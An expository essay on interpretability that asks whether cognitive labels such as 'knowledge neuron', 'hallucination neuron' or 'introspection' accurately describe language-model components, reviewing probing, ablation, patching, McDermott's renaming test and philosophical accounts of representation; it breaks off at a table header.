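# Whether neural network components can be said to hold "knowledge" or "syntax"

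## Components of a language model and how researchers study them

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words, given the words around them. Researchers can record every number the network computes and change any of them mid-calculation. When they find a part whose activity corresponds to something familiar, they often name the part after it, as with "knowledge neurons", which supposedly hold facts, and "syntax units". The dispute is over whether such names can accurately describe part of a network. This question is narrower than whether a whole model knows anything, and a person could believe that a model knows things while rejecting these names for its parts.

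BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, predicts missing words in sentences. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found a single neuron in BERT whose removal makes "these" and "those" less likely. The neuron may hold knowledge of the plural, or it may only make certain words more likely alongside certain others, with linguists supplying the grammar when they interpret it. Both descriptions fit most of what the neuron does, so choosing between them requires care about what a neuron is and what an experiment on one can establish.

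### From text to a prediction

Like nearly all language models since, BERT is a transformer, a type of network that dates from 2017. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. From then on every token position has its own vector, and a stack of layers revises it. The revision is always an addition, as Rai, Zhou and colleagues explain in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024). If h stands for the vectors that enter a layer, then, leaving out a step that rescales them, the layer computes

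h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. At any depth it equals the initial vector plus everything the layers have added so far, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) can treat a model's computation as a sum of contributions from separate parts. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a vector for each vocabulary entry. Each comparison gives a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

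Most models, including the GPT series, predict the next token from the tokens before it. BERT predicts a hidden token from the text on both sides. This difference matters for the plural neuron because, in "Carl cures ___ horses", the noun that decides between "that" and "those" comes after the gap.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query from the vector at one position, and a key and a value from the vector at each position it can draw on. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that position gets. (The weights are the softmax of query · key / √d, where d is the number of entries in the key.) The head then takes the weighted average of the values, multiplies it by another matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. In the example, a head could bring information about "horses" to the gap.

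The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward layer) works on each position by itself. It consists of many neurons side by side, and each of them does very little. A neuron computes its activation

a = σ(w · h′ + b),

where w is its list of input weights, b an offset and σ a simple non-linear function (in the original transformer, one that turns negative numbers into zero). It then adds a × v to the residual stream, where v is the neuron's output vector. Training fixes w, b and v. On a new sentence only a changes, so whatever a neuron does, it does by adding more or less of the same vector. If v points in a direction that scores highly for "these" and "those" in the final comparison, a higher activation makes those words likelier, unless later layers cancel or redirect the effect.

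*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier work in the same way: MLP neurons detect patterns in text and promote vocabulary items. Some researchers go further and compare w and v to the key and the stored value in a memory. The formula is more complicated in newer architectures such as Llama 3, which has a gated MLP, and DeepSeek-V3, which divides the MLP among many "experts", but the basic description still applies.

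A component can be a neuron, a set of neurons, an attention head, a whole layer, or a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed pattern of activity across many neurons. One reason to treat neurons as natural units is that σ acts on each of them separately, whereas the residual stream has no preferred axes. But many neurons are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conclude that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, heads and layers. Much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that represent a model's activity as a sum of a few directions from a very large set.

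The case for neurons has since recovered somewhat. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, and that about a hundred neurons are enough to control whether a model makes its verbs agree with their subjects. That is a small number for a network of this kind, but it is still a reason to be wary of calling any single neuron an "agreement neuron".

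### What each method can show

Probing examines a model without changing it. A researcher records a component's activations on many inputs, labels each input (as singular or plural, say) and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. If the classifier succeeds on new inputs, the property can be decoded from the component's activations, but the model may not use it. The classifier may also be relying on a different property. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the case of a probe for grammatical category that succeeds because the activations encode which word is present, and the category can be inferred from the word. One standard check trains a second probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy from that of the first. A small difference means that the probe could have learned almost any labels. Even with such checks, the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points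 out that people have interpreted a good score in different ways, including as a sign of the quality of a representation and of how easily information can be extracted from it.

Attribution estimates how much a component contributes to a particular output. For a neuron with activation a, and with P(x) as the probability of some chosen word when the activation is x, Niu and colleagues use the score

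α = a ∫₀¹ P′(γa) dγ.

Researchers raise the neuron's activation from zero to its actual value in small steps, use the slope of the word's probability to estimate how much it changes at each step, and add up the changes. Since only this one neuron varies, the integral equals P(a) − P(0), the probability of the word with the neuron working normally minus its probability with the neuron off. Versions that need less computation take the slope at a single point and extrapolate. This lets a researcher score every connection in a model at once, but it misses effects that are not proportional to the change in activation.

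An attribution score concerns one word in one prompt. Getting from there to "the neuron for the plural" takes a selection rule. Niu and colleagues, who follow an earlier method here, keep the neurons that reach 20% of the top score in at least 70% of the prompts, and then shift the second threshold in steps of five points until between two and five neurons remain. The procedure aims at a short list, so the shortness of the final list is not in itself a discovery. (They also report how many neurons pass before any adjustment, which is the more telling number.)

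Researchers can test a component's role directly by ablation, which means switching the component off and observing what changes. They usually set its activation to zero, but zero has no special meaning inside a network, and doing so can put the model in a state that ordinary text never produces. Some researchers therefore substitute the component's average activation. With either method, a drop in performance shows that the component affected the behaviour, but not which aspect of the sentence it was processing.

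Activation patching helps narrow down what information a component carries. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain it in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence while replacing one component's activation with the saved one. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries something that depends on the landmark. Both sentences are in English and about a location, so the comparison does not pick out components that respond only to those features.

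Copying activations from a prompt that works into one that does not tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy example in which the two tests give different results. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" by means of an attention head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron, which responds to the combination and raises the score of "Prize". Copying the neuron's activation alone into a run on random words restores "Prize". This does not show that the neuron produces the completion alone, because in an ordinary run it depends on the head, and disabling either one ruins the completion.

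Null results can also make a component look less important than it is, because some models have backup heads that take over when the usual ones fail. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup heads made up for about 70% of the lost effect. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) varied how they corrupted the prompt and measured success, and found that such choices could lead to quite different conclusions about which components matter.

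In model editing, researchers use findings about where a fact is located to try to change the model's answer about that fact, by adjusting a few activations or weights. ROME, a well-known method, makes a small correction to the output weights of one MLP layer. Suppose the edit is meant to change Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome. Researchers test whether the model now answers "Rome" (reliability), whether it still does so when they rephrase the question (generality), and whether its answers about other countries' capitals stay the same (locality). If an edit passes all three tests, researchers have found a place where they can change the answer, but not necessarily where the model stores the fact. Barez and colleagues warn that a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of the mechanism.

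### Minimal pairs and BLiMP

Patching and editing both work best when there is exactly one thing to change. This is harder to arrange for facts than for grammar, because a fact has many wrong alternatives, such as every city that is not the capital of Canada. For grammar, linguists have long used minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one feature and of which only one is acceptable, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs".

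The standard collection for English is the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (*BLiMP*), which Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) built from templates and a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, and each set isolates one contrast. The sets are grouped into 12 broader phenomena, from agreement to the placement of words like "ever". One phenomenon can take several sets. For determiners and nouns, for example, some sets vary the noun and others the determiner. A model scores a point whenever it gives the acceptable sentence in a pair the higher probability. The test doesn't require training a classifier on top of the model, so the score can't reflect what a classifier learned. Human majorities agreed with the benchmark's labels 96.4% of the time.

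The early results already raise the same problem as the plural neuron. On agreement between determiners and nouns, GPT-2 picked the right sentence in 93.3% of pairs, about level with individual human raters at 92.2%. But a 5-gram model, which uses statistics on sequences of at most five words, scored 70.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. So a model can capture a fair part of this "grammatical" contrast by storing only which words tend to follow which.

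The templates have also drawn criticism. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that they often produce implausible sentences with little structural variety. Warstadt and colleagues had conceded that some sentences are implausible (one is "Sam ran around some glaciers") but argued that both members of a pair are equally odd, so any difference in probability still comes from the grammar. That seems right, but it does not address the lack of variety, which is the more serious problem for research on components. If every sentence in a set has much the same structure, a neuron that tracks that structure will look the same as one that tracks the grammatical rule.

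### Where, what kind, and part or whole

When researchers call part of a model a "plural neuron", they identify a location, say what kind of thing is there, and attribute that thing to the part rather than to the whole model.

Ablation and patching mainly provide evidence about location. They can establish that a particular neuron, and not its neighbour, affects whether the model produces "these", but they leave open what the neuron contributes. It could be, for example, a rule of grammar, a record of which words occur together, or something ordinary language has no name for. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) draw a related distinction between the internal states that represent something and what those states represent. They ask, for instance, whether language models represent causal facts about real things or only the syntactic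 and distributional properties of words. A map of active neurons cannot settle that question by itself. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish research that starts with a component and looks for its role from research that starts with a concept and looks for a matching component. In the second kind, researchers choose the label before they have the evidence, which can obscure the difference between locating a component and identifying what it contributes. A search for "plural", for example, can return the best available match even if that match is poor.

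A model might grasp grammatical number in English even if none of its neurons does, just as a clock keeps time though no single gear does. Niu and colleagues say of the neurons they found that "the final decision still lies with the rest of the model". But a label such as "knowledge" or "syntax" that fails for one neuron could still fit a circuit of a hundred, so the whole model need not be the only candidate. Biologists explain things at the level of molecules, cells and organs without treating one level as the real one, and Williams and colleagues see no reason why networks should be different.

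## Cognitive labels and the case for and against them

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott attacked artificial intelligence researchers for choosing labels before they had the evidence to support them. *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* criticized hand-written programs with parts named UNDERSTAND or GOAL, and called such names "wishful mnemonics". Nobody writes a language model's neurons by hand, but people do name them, and most of his argument applies to those names too.

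### McDermott's renaming test

If a programmer changes a procedure's name from UNDERSTAND to G0034 throughout a program, the outputs stay exactly the same. But the name affects readers, who know what understanding involves in people and assume that the procedure does at least some of it. In a summary of McDermott's essay for programmers, Ireson-Paine describes these as names for what you would like a program to do, not for what it does. McDermott charged that they beg the question, because a researcher who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND assumes that it understands something, which the researcher was supposed to show.

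*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes McDermott's remedy: the researcher should call the procedure G0034 and then try to convince someone that G0034 "implements some part of understanding". This puts the burden of proof on the researcher, who may use the cognitive name after making the case under the neutral one.

He applied the test to programs that stored ideas as networks of linked words. One such network might connect the node HAPPINESS to the node STATE-OF-MIND with an "is a" link. If the second node is renamed G1073, the program holds only that happiness is a G1073, which, he wrote, "looks much more dubious". Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You* replaces every name, after which nobody could work out whether the network was about happiness or hamburgers: "If you delete the suggestive English names, they don't grow back." By this test, a label is justified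 if someone who had never seen it could recover it, or something close to it, from what the component does.

When a cognitive label is replaced, the new name is often duller. C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver* records McDermott's suggestion that the program of that name should have been called the "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

The test is fairer to language models than to his examples. The HAPPINESS node had nothing inside it, whereas a neuron has input weights, an output vector and measurable effects on the rest of the network, which give researchers a basis for recovering a descriptive name. A neuron also starts with a neutral name, such as "layer 16, neuron 4146". The wishful step comes when a researcher replaces that name with a word like "knowledge".

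Mitchell extended the complaint from the parts of programs to the ways people describe and test them. An IBM executive had said that Watson could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds, and a developer of the Go program AlphaGo had spoken of what it "thought" about its chances. Mitchell's more original point concerns benchmarks, which researchers name after the skills they hope to measure. When programs outscored people on the General Language Understanding Evaluation, headlines said that machines had beaten humans at understanding language, but some programs had scored well by exploiting statistical shortcuts in the test questions. Models have improved greatly since 2021, but a high score still shows only that a model can do what the test items require. The same problem affects components, because researchers usually find them with a dataset and can easily end up naming a neuron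 after that dataset.

### Where labels come from now

The most direct way to label a component is to collect the texts that activate it most and look for what they have in common. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe the best-known result of this method, a direction in the activations of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that researchers labelled "Golden Gate Bridge". It responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. These responses would fit the label "bridge" or "famous landmark" equally well, so the researchers also checked that other bridges and landmarks produced only weaker activity. When they amplified the direction and asked the model for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's, it answered "The Golden Gate Bridge itself." Few labels have this much support, and a list of top-activating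 texts alone shows neither the component's weaker responses nor its effects.

Another method is to compare two sets of prompts. If a_c is the model's average activity on prompts about some concept c, and a_baseline its activity on neutral prompts, the difference

v_c = a_c − a_baseline

is a direction that researchers then label "c". It contains everything that differs between the two sets, whether or not the researcher had it in mind. In Lindsey (2026), *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, one such direction came from subtracting activity on ordinary text from activity on text in capital letters. Lindsey labelled it "all caps". When he added it to the activations of Claude Opus 4.1 and asked about it, the model described something to do with loudness or shouting. Both labels fit the contrast, since people write in capitals to shout.

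A large model has too many neurons for people to label by hand, so researchers have used language models to label them. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI did this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They gave GPT-4 texts along with a neuron's activation on each word, and GPT-4 wrote a short description, such as "references to movies". They then gave GPT-4 only the description and had it predict the neuron's activations on other texts. The closer the predictions were to the real activations, the higher the description scored, with 1 for a perfect match. Just over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but most descriptions scored poorly.

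*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) treated each description as a claim that the neuron is active on all texts about the concept it names and on no others. It also tested whether intervening on the neuron changed how the model handled that concept. Even the descriptions that GPT-4 scored most confidently had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the expected kind. A description can match a neuron's activity on a sample of texts but have many exceptions elsewhere, and the rest of the network may not use the neuron for that purpose.

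Later work has found two further weaknesses in automatic labels. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) found that descriptions based on activating texts often miss what a component does to the output, and that adding the words it promotes improves them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights and found that the automatic labels scored about as well as labels for trained models. A random network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on which words are in the input, and an automatic labeller can find a theme in those words. So a label can fit a component closely without being evidence that the model has learned the concept.

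### Do "hallucination neurons" exist?

In this field, a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In 2025, Gao and colleagues reported that a tiny fraction of a model's neurons, which they named H-Neurons, predict hallucinations and help cause them. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), Cavus, Sabu and colleagues repeated the search in two small Google models, Gemma 3 4B and its medical variant MedGemma 4B, each with 348,160 MLP neurons.

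They took 2,000 questions from each of three collections, covering general trivia, biomedicine and web searches, and had the model answer every question ten times. They labelled a case "faithful" if all ten answers were right and "hallucinated" if all ten were wrong, and discarded the rest. For each remaining case they measured how much every neuron contributed to its layer's output, then trained a classifier on these measurements to separate the two groups. The classifier used an L1 penalty, which pushes most of its weights to exactly zero. The neurons with nonzero weights were the H-Neurons.

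In Gemma there were nine such neurons for trivia, eight for biomedicine and four for web searches. Cavus and colleagues measured how well they worked by the probability that the classifier ranks a random hallucinated case above a random faithful one; guessing would give 0.5. The scores were 0.811 for trivia, 0.974 for biomedicine and 0.628 for web searches. So in each of the first two collections, fewer than ten neurons out of a third of a million carry a good deal of information about whether the model will get an answer wrong.

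The causal test is harder to interpret. Switching off the nine trivia neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, and switching off MedGemma's seven biomedical neurons lowered its accuracy from 48.6% to 47.7%. Both changes were statistically significant, and Cavus and colleagues report that switching off random neurons from the same layers did not reproduce them. They take this as confirmation that H-Neurons have causal control. But if the neurons produced hallucinations, one would expect the model to make fewer mistakes without them. The drop could still be consistent with that role if the model had become more willing to admit ignorance, because Gao and colleagues think the neurons make a model too eager to comply, and the scoring rule counts a refusal as wrong. Accuracy would also fall if the neurons simply did something useful, and the study did not check whether the intervention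 harmed the model's other abilities.

Cavus and colleagues also asked whether these particular neurons are special. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, an L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the others more or less arbitrarily. This seems to have happened here:

- In the runs they checked, 19 of Gemma's 22 H-Neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier had left out.
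- When they resampled the training data and repeated the search, the average overlap between the resulting sets was between 0.45 and 0.69, where 1 means identical sets.
- When they used a different penalty (L2), which spreads weight over correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection ranked among the top neurons.
- No neuron appeared in the selections for all three collections, and the biomedical and web-search sets had none in common.

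Still, the classifier trained on trivia reached 0.868 on the biomedical questions without further training. This suggests that it detects a general signal, but the signal is spread over many correlated neurons, and each search finds only a small sample of them. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 is the best candidate for an exception because it turned up for both trivia and biomedicine and in both models, although nobody has yet switched it off by itself.

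The renaming test replaces the nine trivia neurons' label with neutral names, G1 to G9. The evidence then supports roughly the description "neurons whose activity helps to separate questions this model always gets right from questions it always gets wrong". It does not establish that the neurons are linked to "hallucination", because the two groups of questions also differ in other ways. The questions the model always gets wrong are probably harder and about more obscure subjects, so a neuron that responded to unfamiliar names might also help to separate the groups. Comparing wrong answers with responses such as "I don't know" on equally obscure questions would come closer to justifying the word.

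### Four defences of the labels

Many researchers would reply that a label like "hallucination neuron" is only shorthand that nobody in the field takes literally. Mitchell grants that the scientists behind AlphaGo knew it had no human-like thoughts, but answers that shorthand misleads the public and can also shape how experts see their own systems. The renaming test can check the shorthand defence case by case. Real shorthand can be written out in full, so a researcher can replace the label with the full description wherever it occurs and see whether the conclusions still follow. After the replacement, "Auditors could monitor these nine neurons to flag doubtful answers" still follows, but "We have found where hallucinations come from" does not.

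A stronger reply is that the labels are technical terms, like "work" in physics, which means something different from the everyday word. Philip Agre, an AI researcher turned critic of the field, described this attitude in a 1997 essay that *wishful mnemonics* (2023), a blog post, quotes. He wrote that AI researchers care less about what words such as "planning" mean than about how to define them formally, so that they can use the words to describe how a system operates. In their view, anyone who dislikes a definition is welcome to build a system on a better one. Agre worried that the vagueness of the words makes methods seem more widely applicable than they are, though he did not think researchers were being dishonest.

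A term with an explicit definition passes McDermott's test automatically, because any other name would do as well. But the term then loses the ordinary meaning that made the label interesting. If a hallucination neuron is defined as a neuron with a non-zero weight in a certain classifier, then finding one shows only that the classifier gave some neuron a non-zero weight. A finding worth reporting has to connect the technical sense to the ordinary one, which the definition cannot do. Niu and colleagues' complaint about "misbegotten metaphors" in research on knowledge neurons is partly about sliding from one sense to the other.

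Labels can also suggest hypotheses, and the renaming test removes that benefit. A researcher who knew a component only as G0034 would have little idea what to try next. The name "Golden Gate Bridge" suggests testing other bridges, other landmarks and pictures, and the name "hallucination neuron" suggests that suppressing the neuron will reduce false answers. This defence of labels works only if researchers give up a name when the predictions it suggested fail, though, and published names tend to stick. The sensible compromise is probably to use the suggestive name when designing experiments and the neutral one when reporting results.

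Beckmann and Queloz make the most ambitious case. They argue that language models contain structures "functionally analogous" to human understanding, in the sense of seeing connections, and they distinguish three levels of it. A model has conceptual understanding when one internal feature unites many appearances of the same thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it links such features into facts or keeps track of a changing situation. It has principled understanding, the highest level, when it replaces a collection of memorized cases with a mechanism that generates them all.

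Their main example of the highest level is a small transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113, which means adding them and keeping the remainder after division by 113. So 55 + 71 = 126 gives 13. At first the network only memorized its training examples. After about 10,000 passes through them, its accuracy on sums it had never seen rose to nearly 100%. When the researchers took it apart, they found that it treats each number as a rotation. With w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, the numbers a and b become the angles wa and wb, and the network combines them using the school formula

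cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and its counterpart for the sine. It then gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). The cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens when c is the correct remainder. Because a cosine is nearly flat around its peak, 12 and 14 score almost as well as 13 when k is 1. The network gets around this by adding up the scores for five values of k, and only the right answer does well on all five.

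This mechanism passes the renaming test better than any other example in this section. Someone who knew it only as G0034 could work through the formulas and discover that it performs modular addition. They could then restore the label and explain why the network succeeds on new sums. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, warn that a model can match human behaviour without using the mechanism that the behaviour suggests. The evidence here addresses that concern because the researchers who studied this network examined the mechanism itself.

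It is less clear that the word "understanding" has to be reintroduced too. A person could accept every detail of the rotation algorithm and still deny that the network understands addition, just as most people deny that a pocket calculator does. Beckmann and Queloz can answer that the network's mechanism resembles human understanding in specific respects (it generalizes, and it compresses many cases into one rule), and that a calculator did not discover its rule from examples. That is a reasonable position, but the argument then depends on those respects, and the word "understanding" only summarizes them.

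Beckmann and Queloz's own discussion of larger models suggests further caution about labelling single components. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one pathway produces a rough estimate of about 92, while others compute that the total ends in 5, or in 95, and together they give 95. None of these pathways adds in the ordinary sense, so a researcher who found only one and labelled it "addition" would overstate its role. Beckmann and Queloz treat such parallel mechanisms as normal for language models and conclude that the models' understanding is real but alien. One could equally conclude that the labels should be narrower, with "last-digit circuit" in place of "addition circuit".

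### How testing narrowed "introspection"

Experiments sometimes narrow what a cognitive word can be used to claim without ruling the word out. "Introspection" is a good recent example. It describes an ability of a whole model, but the experiments manipulate labelled directions inside the model.

Lindsey says a model shows introspective awareness if it describes some aspect of its internal state in a way that meets four conditions. The description must be accurate. It must depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. The influence must run inside the network, not through the model reading its own earlier output. And the description must come from an internal representation of the state as a state. To explain the last condition, Lindsey gives the example of a model that is asked what it is thinking about while someone stimulates neurons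 that make it produce the word "love". It may output "I am thinking about love" merely because "love" was the most likely next word after "I am thinking about".

To test for the ability, Lindsey told models that researchers might inject "thoughts" into their activations, added a concept direction on only some trials, and asked whether the model detected anything. He asked for a yes or no first to address the "love" problem, since an impulse to say "bread" does not by itself produce a "yes". At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey called the ability highly unreliable and said he had not directly demonstrated the fourth condition.

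In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested whether detecting an injection and naming the concept are separate abilities. They used 821 concepts and two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. With injection at the best layer for each measure, Qwen reported an injected thought in 53.9% of coherent responses but named the right concept in only 13.9%. Neither model reported an injection in any of the 80 control trials without one. "Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should be related to it, such as "cake" for "bread".

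Other manipulations affected naming much more than detection. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection just before Qwen began its answer, it reported injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept far less often when the injection was at later layers. Correct guesses also came later in the answer than wrong ones. They propose that the model detects an anomaly and then produces a default guess, unless the continuing injection pushes it towards the right word. The naming may therefore be a case of Lindsey's "love" problem, although the detection is not.

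Even the detection needed controls. At one setting, Qwen also answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some genuine detection remains, because at the layers they rely on, Qwen answered yes to the real question more often than to any of these control questions.

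Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, narrowed the claim again. In the earlier experiments, "someone altered my activations" and "something here is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials. They added a condition in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept and nobody touched its activations. Four open models often reported an injection there too, even with explicit instructions to tell the two cases apart. That points to a general sensitivity to anything odd. (They could not run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey had used.)

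In a thought experiment much like McDermott's renaming, Singh and colleagues propose a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of the activations passes a threshold. The rule would detect many injections through a direct internal cause, but few people would call it introspection if it were first described to them as a threshold rule. Lederman and Mahowald still call what they found introspection because, they say, people may not do much better. In an influential 1977 account, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often make up explanations of their own mental processes after the fact. If human introspection can consist of detecting that something happened and inventing the rest, the word may still apply to Qwen, but it no longer implies that the model can tell what the injected thought was.

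## What it takes for a component to represent something

The name "plural neuron" may mean only that the neuron represents the plural, not that it knows any grammar. Representation requires less than knowledge, which has to be true. A map can represent a street that does not exist. But representation requires more than correlation. Green leaves correlate with past sunlight, but it would be odd to say that a leaf represents the sun.

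*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), the source of the heart and leaf examples, compares the senses of "representation" across several fields. In the loosest sense, common in machine learning, any internal state that carries information about something represents it. A stricter sense requires that the information serves the system's goals or comes in a format the system could use. The retina's output contains information about which object a person is looking at, but the format isn't usable in this sense because the brain has to process the output heavily to extract that information. The strictest sense requires that the system actually uses the information. Nearly every neuron represents something in the loosest sense, so labeling a neuron on that basis tells us very little about it.

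### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. On a paper map, the vehicle is the printed lines and the content is the streets. In a network, the vehicle might be one neuron's activation or a direction in activation space, and the content might be "plural".

Researchers use the word "feature" both for things inside a network and for things in its input. Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collected examples from two influential papers. Olah and colleagues (2020) wrote that "Features are connected by weights", which can only be true of things inside a network, but they also wrote of "dog related features, including heads", which belong to dogs. Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly used the word for properties of an image, such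 as the colour red, and sometimes for neurons and directions. This ambiguity makes it easy to confuse different claims. "The model has a plural feature" may mean that some neuron affects the choice of "these" or that the model detects plurality, and ablation alone can establish only the first.

Williams and colleagues point out that a vehicle could represent an object, a property, a relation or an entire fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France. A neuron that represented "plural" perfectly would represent a property, but that alone would not make it represent the fact that "these" goes with plural nouns, which is the kind of thing people know when they know English grammar. Even representing the whole fact would not be enough for knowledge, because a system can represent that the house is on fire without believing it.

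### Harding's three conditions

The most detailed proposal for testing such claims in language models comes from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. She divides a model at the component under study. The part upstream turns an input s into an activation vector h(s), and the part downstream turns that vector into an output. The vehicle is the whole pattern of activations over the inputs of some task, because a single vector carries no information unless it could have been different. The pattern represents a property Z if it meets three conditions:

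- **Information:** the pattern bears information about Z.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for the activation vector to misrepresent Z for some input in the task.

Harding regards these as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

To test for information, a researcher trains a probe. The quantity of interest is the mutual information

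I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activations and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss, which penalizes wrong and unsure predictions, is never lower than H(Z | h). A probe with a low loss therefore guarantees a minimum amount of information, but a poor probe proves nothing, since a better one might exist.

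The test for whether the downstream part of a model uses information about Z is to reduce that information and see how the output changes. Nobody knows exactly how the downstream part processes the activations, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for it. The intervention must make every plausible probe for Z less certain while leaving the predictions of probes for other properties roughly as they were. The output must then get worse in a way that fits the loss of information about Z. Suppose that after "the man with the children" a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. Without information about number, it should give each about 50%. If it instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the intervention has changed something other than the information about number.

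The third condition is needed because information alone does not distinguish correct representations from incorrect ones. Baker and colleagues describe a person in prism glasses who reaches left for an object on the right. The person's visual states carry as much information about location as anyone else's, but they misrepresent it. A researcher can test for this kind of error by correcting it. In a hypothetical example from Harding, BERT judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, possibly because it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. The researcher adjusts a component's activations until the probes classify the word as a noun, while holding other properties steady. If BERT then finds the sentence more acceptable, the component was probably misrepresenting the word.

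Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, would drop this condition. If a map of Toronto is correct only about the highways, a driver who stays on them will do as well with it as with an accurate map, so a less accurate map doesn't always make a driver less successful. This seems to me to count more against the test than against the condition.

 The highway map can plainly misrepresent, but correcting its side streets would not help this driver, so Harding's test would miss the errors.

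Yetman also objects to tying representation to one task, because a good map explains trips between any two points in the city. This objection affects how components should be labelled. If a neuron represents number only for choosing between "this" and "these", it deserves a narrower name than "plural neuron". Yetman's own account requires information that the system can exploit and a component whose causal role in behaviour stays reliable when conditions change.

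### Why erasing a property can mislead

Iterative null space projection, a popular way to remove a property from a model's activations, shows how demanding the condition on use is. For a property with two values, a linear probe amounts to a direction w in activation space, and its score for an activation vector h is w · h. If w has length one, the method replaces h with

h′ = h − (w · h) w.

The probe's score is now zero for every input. Researchers then train a new probe on what remains, remove its direction too, and continue until no linear probe succeeds.

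Now suppose that another property, Y, lies along a direction u. Its score becomes

u · h′ = u · h − (w · h)(u · w),

which differs from the old score unless w · h is zero or the two directions are at right angles. When there are more properties than dimensions, they cannot all be at right angles to one another. Take "The man with the children ___ at us", where the model should prefer "waves" to "wave". If projection makes it worse at this, it may have lost information about number, which was the hypothesis, or about which noun is the subject. The result fits both, and this is why Harding thinks that the method fails to separate the hypothesized content from a confounded one.

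She adds that a non-linear probe can sometimes recover the property after the projection, so the method may also remove too little. She accepts the method as coarse evidence, and suggests changing the activations in small steps with a penalty for disturbing the probes for other properties. Activation patching avoids some of these problems by using two inputs that differ in one respect. But it assumes that the model represents the second input correctly, which is part of what the researcher wants to find out.

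### When the probe learns the property by itself

Even the test for information can go wrong. The classic demonstration is Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo. They also built a control task, which assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag in every sentence. These assignments have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

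| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
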